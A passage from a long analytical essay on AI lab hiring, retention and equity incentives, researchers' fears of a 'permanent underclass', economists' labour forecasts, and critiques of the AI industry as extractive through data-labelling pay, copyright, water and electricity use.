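These motives probably matter most to people who are already rich. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Shazeer had probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal that brought him back to Google, according to Fortune (2026), so more money would change his life very little. But Fortune also presumed that he had already completed any period he had to stay to receive the full payment. If so, deferred pay may have kept him at Google until then.

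### Who stays, and what the figures measure

The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that used LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many new hires were still at each company two years later. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from Zeki Data, which used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Zeki counted how many people arrived for each one who left.

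| Company | Still there after two years | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | – |

The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind in the first column means little. If Anthropic had hired 200 people in the period, chance could easily move its figure by five points either way. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is less likely to be due to chance.

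The number of people a company hires for each one who leaves depends heavily on how fast it is growing. Suppose a lab of 1,000 people loses 100 in a year. To grow by 27%, it has to hire 370 people, or 3.7 for each one who left. To grow by 152%, it has to hire 1,620, or about 16 for each one who left, even though its staff are no less likely to leave.

Zeki's figures imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough, because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios cover only 2025. But they support SignalFire's finding that Anthropic keeps people better than OpenAI does.

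SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to its culture and the autonomy it gives researchers, but employment dates can't show why anyone stayed. Anthropic's staff may have stayed because they believed in the mission or because their shares were rising in value. Labs also keep staff through strict noncompete clauses, which stop leavers from joining a competitor for a time, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). California generally doesn't enforce these clauses, so they are more likely to keep people at labs in London, where DeepMind is based.

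DeepMind's recent losses show how hard it is to tell whether people leave for money or because of the work. In 2023 it hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, compared with about two now. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, and falling morale. Over the same period, DeepMind restricted what its researchers could publish and moved many of them towards products. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab. Those people might have left even if other companies had offered them no more than DeepMind paid.

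### Hiring for the mission

A single unnamed source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new recruits are coming to Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. The Next Web reports that critics replied that Anthropic itself pays the most.

The worry is plausible even if nobody at Anthropic has changed their mind, because newer employees may have joined for different reasons. The company grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. People who joined in 2021 were taking a chance on a start-up, while recent applicants could see how rich their predecessors had become. The jobs have changed as well. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising about 90 jobs in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering.

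Anthropic tries to find out in interviews which applicants care about its mission. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety costing the company revenue. Two former employees said the question was new, although anonymous posts suggest that interviewers were already asking it in 2025.

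The interview question is useful only if people who came for the money find it harder to answer well, but a good answer seems easy to fake. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock price went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Other candidates can read that post and learn to give the opposite answer.

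Suppose again that 100 people apply, 60 mainly for the money and 40 for the mission. If the question screens out 30% of the money-driven applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the others, 80 people pass. Of those, 42 came mainly for the money, so their share falls only from 60% to 52.5%. Lower pay would probably put off more of them, but Anthropic would also lose some good engineers to labs that pay more. No lab has published data on whether the people it hires for their commitment behave differently at work.

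### Shares that hold people and wealth that frees them

Suppose an engineer joins a lab with $4 million of shares that vest in equal parts over four years. After a year, she has yet to receive shares that were worth $3 million when she joined. If the share price has tripled, they are now worth $9 million. She loses them if she leaves, so a rival has to offer her more than $9 million to make the move pay, and that amount rises with the lab's share price.

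Benson said Anthropic had lost very few people because its staff understood what they could give up by leaving, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. He may be right, but this is the opinion of someone whose business is trading private shares.

Anthropic has also tied the chance to sell shares to length of service. In May 2025 it offered to buy up to $2 million of shares from each current or former employee who had worked there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. SignalFire measured retention at the same two-year point, so some of the 80% who stayed may have been waiting for a chance to sell.

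In 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule that new staff had to work for six months before any of their shares vested. This makes its offers more attractive, but a new recruit who dislikes the place can now quit within six months without losing all their shares.

Once people can sell their shares, wealth can make it easier to leave. An engineer with $10 million in the bank can resign in protest, start a company, fund safety work or retire. Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 after 27 years to launch a start-up with three colleagues, and he presumably didn't need to worry about his salary. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in its offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). They each received about $270 million before tax and kept nearly 99% of their shares.

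Some people don't feel free even after they become wealthy. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich tech workers, told Axios that engineers with a lot of equity often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended.

Anthropic's offering should make it easier to see which effect is stronger. Staff hired by 2023 have probably received most of their original shares, while people hired in 2025 and 2026 are still waiting for most of theirs. If unvested shares keep people at the company, the early staff should leave at a higher rate than later hires, especially after the company reports its 2026 results and they can sell more. If the early staff stay, that would be better evidence of commitment than what they say in interviews, although some may stay because they expect the share price to keep rising.

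## Why do ambitious people in AI feel they have little time?

Many people who want jobs at AI labs feel they have to get one now, and high pay doesn't explain that urgency. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026), an essay for The New York Times, quoted Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder who had dropped out of Stanford. He expected AI to take over all software soon and robots to take over physical work, which would make this year a human's "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

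### What lab researchers told Jasmine Sun

The essay grew out of a personal project in which Sun interviewed researchers from frontier labs individually, for about an hour each, about how they thought AI would change the world. They included friends, acquaintances and strangers, and all spoke off the record. She described the project in an 80,000 Hours interview with host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded on 4 June 2026. For the essay, she interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts over two and a half months, according to her *notes on AI, labor, and China*.

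She asked the lab researchers what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them said they had no idea. They expected few jobs to be left for such a person. Libertarians and leftists gave much the same answer.

Sun then asked why they were building the technology anyway. Most often they hoped for abundance: an end to disease, very cheap goods, and lives of leisure on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Some said somebody would build advanced AI whether or not they took part, so they might as well help make it safer. Some also wanted to own a piece of the future before it arrived. One researcher could hold all of these motives.

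A few influential people in AI told Sun they didn't much mind whether humans stayed in control. One man at a conference said his real worry was that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. Sun thinks such views are rare inside the labs.

Her interviews are good evidence of how some researchers talk, but they don't reliably show how many agree. She didn't draw a random sample or report how many people expressed each view, and nobody else can check off-the-record remarks. People who agree to spend an hour discussing AI's effects on society may also worry about those effects more than their colleagues do. If 30% of researchers were deeply worried, and they were three times as likely as the others to accept an interview, about 56% of the interviewees would be deeply worried.

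On the other hand, an on-the-record survey might have missed the worry altogether. Sun found that people in tech were much gloomier in private about jobs, but "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic".

### The permanent underclass argument

The phrase "permanent underclass" had been spreading through the Bay Area for about a year when Sun discussed her essay with the political scientist Rory Truex. The argument behind it goes like this:

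1. AI and robots become able to do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Employers stop needing people, so most wages collapse.
3. Income goes to whoever owns the AI, the data centres and the factories.
4. Workers also lose their bargaining power, because a strike is no threat when nobody needs the strikers.
5. Nobody can then work their way up, so everyone stays in the class they were in when it happened.
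6. Anyone who wants a good place therefore has to acquire shares now, and a job at a frontier lab is the quickest way to get them.

The best case for the argument is about power more than poverty. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy at the moment. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. Outsiders can beat rich incumbents because the best people are rare, hard to recognise, and often attached to a mission. But if the best researcher is an AI, anyone who can pay for the computers can run a thousand copies of it. Rich people could then buy results directly, and a talented person without money would have little to offer.

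Governments would also have less reason to look after people. A modern state needs educated workers to compete with other states, and soldiers and officials to follow its orders. If AI could run both the economy and the army, a government might still pay everyone a generous basic income, but only out of kindness. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has similarly told Axios that democracy depends on the average person having economic leverage.

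This argument is a better reason to worry about society as a whole than to buy shares, though the worry is serious. A share is a legal claim that is worth something only if a government enforces it, and a government that no longer needs its workers may also see no need to protect small shareholders.

Since November, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares in Anthropic. But the argument still favours working at a lab over investing savings. If $5,000 of shares rose tenfold, they would be worth only $50,000, which is too little to live on indefinitely, while the company's employees hold tens of millions of dollars each on average.

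Students also have some reason to feel that their chance of joining a lab is shrinking. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its AI agents take on more work. That share fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The number of juniors hired did not necessarily fall, because it would have stayed the same if Anthropic's total technical hiring had tripled over the same period.

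Sun calls the underclass phrase partly an "edgy joke" and doesn't think most people believe it literally. She took it seriously because people she knew were basing their job choices on it. Those choices don't show whether they believe it, though, since someone who simply wanted more money would take the same job.

What people do with their shares is more revealing. Someone who really thought that ownership would soon be the only source of power ought to keep every share, but Sun reports that Anthropic's staff have committed billions of dollars to charities. This is only mild evidence that they don't hold this fear, because many of them could give away most of what they have and still be rich.

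### Why most economists expect something milder

The usual objection, made in City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, is that workers who lose one job to machines will always find another because "people's wants are infinite". The article adds that the white-collar workers most exposed to AI are also among the best at switching jobs. The economist David Autor also expects new industries, and points out that our ancestors couldn't have imagined flight attendants.

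Sun replies that more demand for goods doesn't have to mean more demand for people. If AI learns new tasks faster than people can retrain, it will take the new jobs too. She also rejects Sam Altman's hope that companies can build AI to assist workers without replacing them. An image generator may help a senior designer try out ideas but also leave the firm with no reason to employ a junior designer.

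Economists point out that scarce computing can protect human wages, but only while it stays scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can earn $100 designing drugs or $20 tutoring children. Its owner will use it for drugs and leave the tutoring to people, even if the AI is the better tutor. Once there is enough computing for both uses, a human tutor can't charge much more than the computing costs, unless parents will pay extra for a human.

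Some of them surely will. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, hopes society will choose to employ far more teachers and nurses. Sun is less confident, partly because she herself stopped seeing her therapist and talked to Claude more after the therapist doubled her rates.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public. The median person in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall slightly, about as much as an ageing population would explain.

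The researchers then asked people to imagine rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Experts still expected most adults to remain in the labour force, though the share would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists thought wealth would become more unequal, with the richest tenth of households owning 80% of it.

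Most of these economists therefore accept, at least for the sake of argument, that AI could do nearly everything, but they still don't think wages and work would collapse. They disagree with the San Francisco view mainly about what would happen to the economy afterwards. Karger and colleagues found the same among experts generally, who disagreed more about the effects of very capable AI than about how soon it would arrive.

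Evidence from the job market so far is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark saw a similar fall, but it had little to do with which firms had adopted AI. Even if the optimists are eventually right, workers may suffer in the short run, which can last a lifetime, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey.

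### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Mechanize is a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy. Its founders wrote that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. This is another example of technological determinism, which lets researchers expect great harm from AI without feeling responsible for it.

Determinism, the view that AI will develop in much the same way whatever any one person does, is hard to reconcile with the labs' pay. If a researcher is worth tens of millions of dollars because hardly anyone else can do her work, her absence should make some difference. She might reply that leaving would only change which lab wins, or delay advanced AI by a day. But if each of 1,000 researchers brings it forward by one day, together they bring it forward by 2.7 years. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or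 two could make AI much safer.

Sun offers the internet as a counterexample to determinism. She told 80,000 Hours that early designers such as Vint Cerf believed it should be open to every network, and that we still use the open protocols they chose. Perhaps somebody would have built a global network without them, but it might have worked quite differently.

Sun also found determinism in China, where very few of the people she met could hope for shares in an American lab. Workers there told her they had to use AI to keep up with their rivals. When she told her 24-year-old cousin that American graduates blamed AI for the lack of jobs, he said the problem in China was too many people. Fierce competition for good jobs seems enough to make people feel short of time, even without AI.

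### Long hours and the word "doomer"

In April 2026, Sun described Anthropic employees who wondered about a future without work "while pulling 80-hour workweeks". Many engineers also left several AI agents running overnight. Eighty hours is more than China's "996" schedule, which is 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours. But Sun's figure comes from conversations, and she doesn't say how many people work that much, so it can't be treated as an average.

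Long hours can be a way to prove commitment, because managers can see who stays late more easily than who cares most about the work. Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor found evidence in *Rat Race Redux* (1996) that two large law firms used long hours to judge which junior lawyers deserved promotion. In such a firm, everyone might prefer to go home earlier, but nobody wants to look less committed by leaving first.

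AI agents give people a more practical reason to stay late, because agents may be left without instructions when an engineer goes to bed. By August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic's staff were working about six hours for every hour the staff worked, and 19 hours for every hour in research. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees outside the technical teams would need half their working week just to read everything their agents produced.

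Status also depends on which company people start or join. Sun told 80,000 Hours about "vice signalling", where founders win admiration by sounding reckless. Her examples were Mechanize and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". The founders may not mean what they say, since a provocative slogan is cheap advertising. But a 22-year-old who hears it may still conclude that caution is for people who can't build anything.

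Venture investors and start-up founders use "doomer" as an insult for anyone who wants to slow AI down or regulate it, implying that the person is timid and would have opposed the Industrial Revolution. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have taken the word to Washington, where Sun says they have persuaded many on the right that AI safety is another name for "woke" regulation.

The insult is much less effective inside the labs, because many people there hold the views it is used to mock. Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists who made major breakthroughs have warned about AI, which gives technical safety research a good deal of prestige. Most capabilities researchers also want their models to behave well, if only because models that misbehave are hard to sell.

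Journalists and policy advocates have a harder time because, if they take the risk of extinction seriously, investors may call them doomers and colleagues may mock them for believing the industry's hype. Sun worries that this deters people who could do independent work on AI, but her evidence is anecdotal. These jobs also pay far less than jobs at the labs, which could by itself explain the shortage of people doing independent work.

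### Are the warnings marketing?

Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether the claims are just marketing. Their suspicion is reasonable for some claims, because AI that could do most office work would be extremely valuable, and a company that warns about lost jobs is also promising investors a large market. Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?* notes that Anthropic's prospectus strongly implied a potential market of $40 trillion a year, based on the economic value of the world's knowledge workers.

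Two months before it went public, Anthropic published three scenarios for the economy. In the most extreme, growth reaches 15% a year while unemployment rises well above the level of an ordinary recession, according to Fortune (2026). Truthdig argues that forecasts like this have fuelled the investment boom.

But in July the company's own economist, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far and didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year (Fortune, 2026). A company that only wanted to advertise job losses would be unlikely to publish that.

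Warnings of extinction make even less sense as advertising. *AI's permanent underclass problem* quotes the economist Noah Smith, who called the industry's message about welfare and extinction "a bad sales pitch, to put it mildly". Voters have reacted badly to it. The gloom that Sun heard in private is also hard to explain as marketing, because nobody markets a product off the record. She found people with no stake in the labs who were just as worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

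The warnings could still win over some researchers. Sun points out that labs spent their early years trying to impress investors and researchers, and many of the best researchers cared about safety. An executive who didn't care about it would have had good reason to pretend. This would explain why executives made so many alarming statements on the record, and why some regret them now that they are trying to win over the public.

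OpenAI's economic messages changed in this way. In 2021 Altman wrote that most people would end up worse off if public policy didn't adapt. After the lobbyist Chris Lehane joined in 2024, according to several of Sun's sources, his team appeared to give less priority to research that might make AI look bad. One employee recalled him refusing to release "something about a problem until we have a solution". Lehane said he wanted economists to inform policy rather than do niche academic research. If the employee is right, OpenAI could have given the public a more favorable picture without saying anything false.

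### Is the optimism bought?

A belief can be convenient and sincere at the same time. In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence less strictly when they like the conclusion it supports. They convince themselves first, so they don't feel that they are lying.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of students the same evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to negotiate a settlement. When the students knew their side before reading the evidence, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence.

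An engineer who receives her shares before thinking hard about AI's dangers is like the students who knew their side first, and so is a critic who has built a career on calling AI a bubble. Their incentives are a reason to check their arguments, but don't show whether those arguments are wrong.

The best available figures on what lab staff believe come from Anthropic. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions. The growth figures below come from entering each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

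| | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% (workers only) | 75% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (users at work only) | 59% |
| Growth in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

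The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about what comes next. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, the median staff member thought that by the end of 2030 AI could do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model. People who expect to automate their own profession in about four years have a reason to hurry.

The survey has some weaknesses. About a quarter of Anthropic's staff answered their employer's internal poll, and those who did may be more enthusiastic about AI than those who didn't. The public could answer "don't know" but staff could not, and the researchers excluded the 12% to 21% of the public who chose that answer on each question. The growth figures also depend heavily on the model. When Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts directly, AI company employees and the public both gave a median of 2.5%.

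Anthropic's staff were more pessimistic about jobs than other workers, the opposite of what we would expect if owning shares simply made people cheerful about AI. Most staff expected American unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most workers outside the company expected about 8% or less. The current rate is 4.2%.

Sacher and colleagues found that people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. Someone trying to avoid guilt would have good reason to deny the link.

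Owning shares could still influence what staff believe about AI's abilities. Anthropic is worth more if AI can do almost any job, even if millions of people lose theirs, so a shareholder can comfortably predict both. The gap may also exist because people who expect powerful AI have more reason to apply. Staff also have larger budgets for using AI than most workers and often try models before the public does.

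Compared with tradespeople and drivers, tech workers elsewhere and people in business and finance also expected AI to take over more of their work. Very few of them could have owned Anthropic shares in August, so exposure to AI, or the kind of work they do, probably explains part of the gap.

The gloom about unemployment is harder to explain by exposure alone. In a separate poll by Anthropic, 54% of Americans who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. Anthropic's staff use AI more than almost anyone, yet they expect far more unemployment than the public does. They may have learned something from the unreleased models or picked up the expectation from each other.

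## What do critics mean when they call the industry extractive?

Critics who call the AI industry extractive think its companies give far too little in return to the people they depend on, most of whom will never own shares in those companies. Workers in Kenya and Colombia label data, authors wrote the books that models were trained on, and towns supply data centres with water and electricity.

### Crawford's mines and Hao's empires

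The best-known version of this argument is Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021). Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, argues that AI is a physical industry that runs on minerals, low-paid workers, and data about almost everything people do. She told TIME that AI is "the extractive industry of the 21st century". She traces a device from the mining of its minerals, through smelting and shipping, to waste dumps in Ghana and Pakistan, where it poisons the water.

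In Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, a 2026 conversation with the architect Marina Otero Verzier, Crawford said the industry still depended on the same three things, but at a scale she couldn't have imagined in 2021. She also counted everything people contribute to AI systems as unpaid labour. That seems too broad, because someone who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet gives the company some data but also gets a working spreadsheet, often for free.

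The journalist Karen Hao compares AI companies to empires in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She explained four parallels in Masters of Scale's *How today's AI giants mirror global empires of the past*:

1. Empires claim resources that aren't theirs and reinterpret the rules to justify it. AI companies copy writing and art from the internet without consent, then call it fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission.
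2. Empires exploit labour. AI companies underpay the people who prepare their data. OpenAI also defines its goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which would weaken every worker's bargaining power.
3. Empires monopolise knowledge. AI companies hire most of the top researchers and censor inconvenient findings, as if oil companies employed most of the world's climate scientists.
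4. Empires say they are the good empire and must grow strong enough to beat an evil one. For OpenAI the evil empire was first Google and is now increasingly China.

The comparison to empires is loose. Many companies underpay people, and many governments exaggerate the threat from a rival, without being empires. Colonial powers took land and labour by force, whereas data workers apply for their jobs. Hao could fairly reply that someone who takes a job during an economic collapse has little choice. But the company hiring that worker didn't cause the collapse, and the job may be the best one available to them.

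The analogy has more force for people whose families lost land to a real empire. Keoni Mahelona, who works for the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, told Hao that colonisers took indigenous people's land and sold it back to them, and that companies now do the same with their data.

Whether a particular deal is extractive depends on who gains, who bears the burden, whether they agreed to it, and what they would have had without the deal.

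### The people who label data

An executive at Appen, which connects AI companies with data workers, told Hao that the industry used to clean the data that went into a model but now puts everything in and controls what comes out. A model trained on descriptions of violence and sexual abuse from the internet can produce more of them, so people have to read and label such descriptions to train a filter.

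In 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo reported that OpenAI had paid an outsourcing company, Sama, $12.50 an hour for this work in Kenya. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, so these workers earned about as much as they might have in a much better job. That weakens the common defense that the industry pays more than local alternatives.

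*Limits to AI Growth* (2025) repeats another common figure, $1.46 an hour, for gig workers in countries such as India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico. One figure for such different economies can't show whether any of these workers is paid well by local standards.

Pay also doesn't measure the harm the work can do. Hao interviewed Mophat Okinyi, who spent his days in Kenya sorting sexual content by type and severity. He became anxious and withdrawn, and couldn't bring himself to tell his wife what his job involved. She left him and took her daughter with her. One case doesn't show how common such harm is, but it is a reason to doubt that workers know what they are agreeing to when they accept the job.

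In Colombia the problem was the contract, which paid workers for tasks but not for the time they spent waiting for them. Hao met a Venezuelan refugee who at first earned several hundred dollars a month through Appen, enough to support her family. Then more workers joined, and she sometimes waited four weeks for a task that might pay a few dollars. Tasks went to whoever claimed them first, and after missing one while out for a walk, she stopped going for walks on weekdays. If she waited 40 hours a week for four weeks to earn $5, she would have made about 3 cents an hour, however generous the rate for the task itself. Because waiting was unpaid, Appen had little reason to limit the number of workers.

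In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Hidden Forces Driving the AI Boom*, the consultant Tim Gordon asked Hao whether this work might be a path to development, since every industrial revolution was grim for the people who lived through it. She answered that workers want such a path, with training, stable pay and healthcare, but almost never get it.

A worker who accepts a job presumably expects it to be better than her alternatives, but she may be wrong. The economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon tested this with nearly 1,000 applicants for factory jobs in Ethiopia, choosing at random who would get an offer. Most of those who took the jobs quit within months. A year later, those who had been offered jobs earned no more than the others and had more health problems. Factory work is different from labelling data, but a similar trial with data workers would be much better evidence than either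 side has now.

Better conditions are possible. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Hao, said her company Affectiva hired its data workers in Cairo as full-time staff with set shifts and health benefits. Raising the pay of 1,000 workers from $2 to $4 an hour would cost about $4 million a year if each worked 2,000 hours. Anthropic now earns that in about half an hour. Leading labs can afford to pay these workers more, so the pressure to grow is a poor excuse for paying them so little.

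### Training on other people's writing

Anthropic downloaded more than 7 million pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a central library was not. Anthropic faced a trial over damages that might have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

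The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026) reports that about 350 authors opted out, some because they hoped to win more on their own. The $1.5 billion payout is the largest known copyright settlement in American history and equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

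The money compensates authors for piracy, not for training. Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup ruled that this was legal. If it had bought every book it used, a typical author would have earned the royalty on one copy, or nothing if the copy was second-hand. If the law had required a licence, authors might have earned more. In 2024 HarperCollins let some of its authors choose whether to accept a three-year AI licence that paid $2,500 a book to the author and another $2,500 to the publisher.

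Authors might not earn much by negotiating separately. Claude would be almost exactly as good without any single book, so a lab could offer each author very little and walk away from anyone who refused. Authors who bargained together could charge more, because Claude would be much worse if it had been trained on none of their books.

American courts haven't settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work (Williams 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The first federal appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner on 29 September 2026. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on its competitor Westlaw's summaries of court cases. The court held that this wasn't fair use, partly because ROSS could have trained on the cases themselves, which were free. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," it wrote, as quoted in National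 Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

The judges counted harm to a growing market for licensing training data, and that reasoning could help other copyright owners. But they distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, because it only found existing passages and didn't write anything new. Defenders of training argue that a model learns from books much as a human novelist does, and that a novelist owes nothing to the authors she read. But a model can write far more books than a novelist can.

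Judge Vince Chhabria took that difference seriously in a case against Meta. He ruled for Meta on the evidence he had, but warned that "market dilution" could defeat fair use in a better-argued case, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). For example, a romance writer might lose most of her readers to AI-written romances even if those books copied none of her sentences.

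The largest dispute is in New York, where publishers who claim rights in 10.8 million works are waiting for a ruling in their case against OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI, arguing that licences would be costly and make it harder for small developers to compete. The National Newspaper Association (2026), whose typical member sells 3,000 to 5,000 copies, replied that local reporting would be lost first. On 4 December, an appeals court revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had stripped copyright information from their articles (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

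### Water and electricity

One well-known claim about AI's water use was wrong by a factor of 1,000. Hao's book claimed that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, pointed out that her figures implied each resident used 0.2 litres a day, a tenth of the minimum an adult needs to drink. Hao (2025) then confirmed that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, and corrected the book.

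| Estimate | Compared with Cerrillos residents' use | Share of the wider water system |
|---|---|---|
| Hao's original claim | 1,045 times | – |
| Hao's correction, at the most Google could draw | 1.045 times | about 10% |
| Masley's estimate of normal use | 0.22 times | about 3% |

The wider system serves about 650,000 people. Masley's estimate assumes that the site would have used a fifth of its allowance, as a Google site in Oregon did. Hao kept the full allowance as her figure because there is no agreed way to adjust it down to likely use, and companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Both numbers are reasonable if readers know that Hao's is the maximum allowed and Masley's is an estimate of actual use.

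Google never took the water. Local activists found the water figure in a 347-page filing and fought the project, and Google halted it after a court ordered the company to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer, according to WIRED (2025). The residents' ability to refuse counts against the imperial analogy, but they had to fight for years.

Hao also corrected a global figure. Her book said that AI would consume 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027, but researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had projected that AI would withdraw that much. Power stations return most of the water they withdraw, and only about 9% of the total would evaporate. In *The AI water issue is fake*, Willison quotes figures by Masley, according to which all American data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 0.2% of the country's freshwater in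 2023.

Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that data centres' water use will be a big problem in places that are already short of water, though it isn't a nationwide crisis. Cooling with less water usually takes more electricity, so a company that responds to complaints about water may emit more carbon.

Electricity is the larger concern. Crawford, citing the International Energy Agency, said that AI would soon use as much energy as Japan. The agency had compared only electricity use, and its figure covered all data centres, not just AI. In 2025 it expected data centres to use about 3% of the world's electricity by 2030. Growth on that scale still places a huge demand on some local grids. The Stratos data centre in Utah could draw 9 gigawatts, twice what the whole state uses now.

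Crawford cites Memphis, where the industry's conduct is harder to defend than its water use in Cerrillos. Elon Musk's xAI couldn't get enough power from the grid there, so it brought in gas turbines that emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde. The neighbourhood already had very high rates of childhood asthma. Its residents didn't agree to breathe the fumes, and their air would have been cleaner without the data centre.

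*Limits to AI Growth* cites an estimate that air pollution from data centres will cause 1,300 deaths a year in the United States by 2030. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so the damage would be about $17 billion a year. Crawford put data centre spending in 2026 at $680 billion. If companies had to pay for the damage, they would probably buy cleaner power and still build nearly as many data centres.

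Masley sees a data centre as a trade in which a town supplies water and gets an industry it can tax. That can be a good deal, but Crawford points out that places compete for data centres by offering tax breaks, which give away much of what the town was supposed to gain. Residents also can't judge the deal if they don't know its terms. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought a newspaper for months to keep Google's water use secret.

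### Does growth make the damage worse?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues doubt that better technology will solve these problems, which their 2026 paper blames on an economy organised around growth. Their main reason is the rebound effect, in which people respond to greater efficiency by producing and consuming more. They belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing growth and aim for wellbeing within environmental limits.

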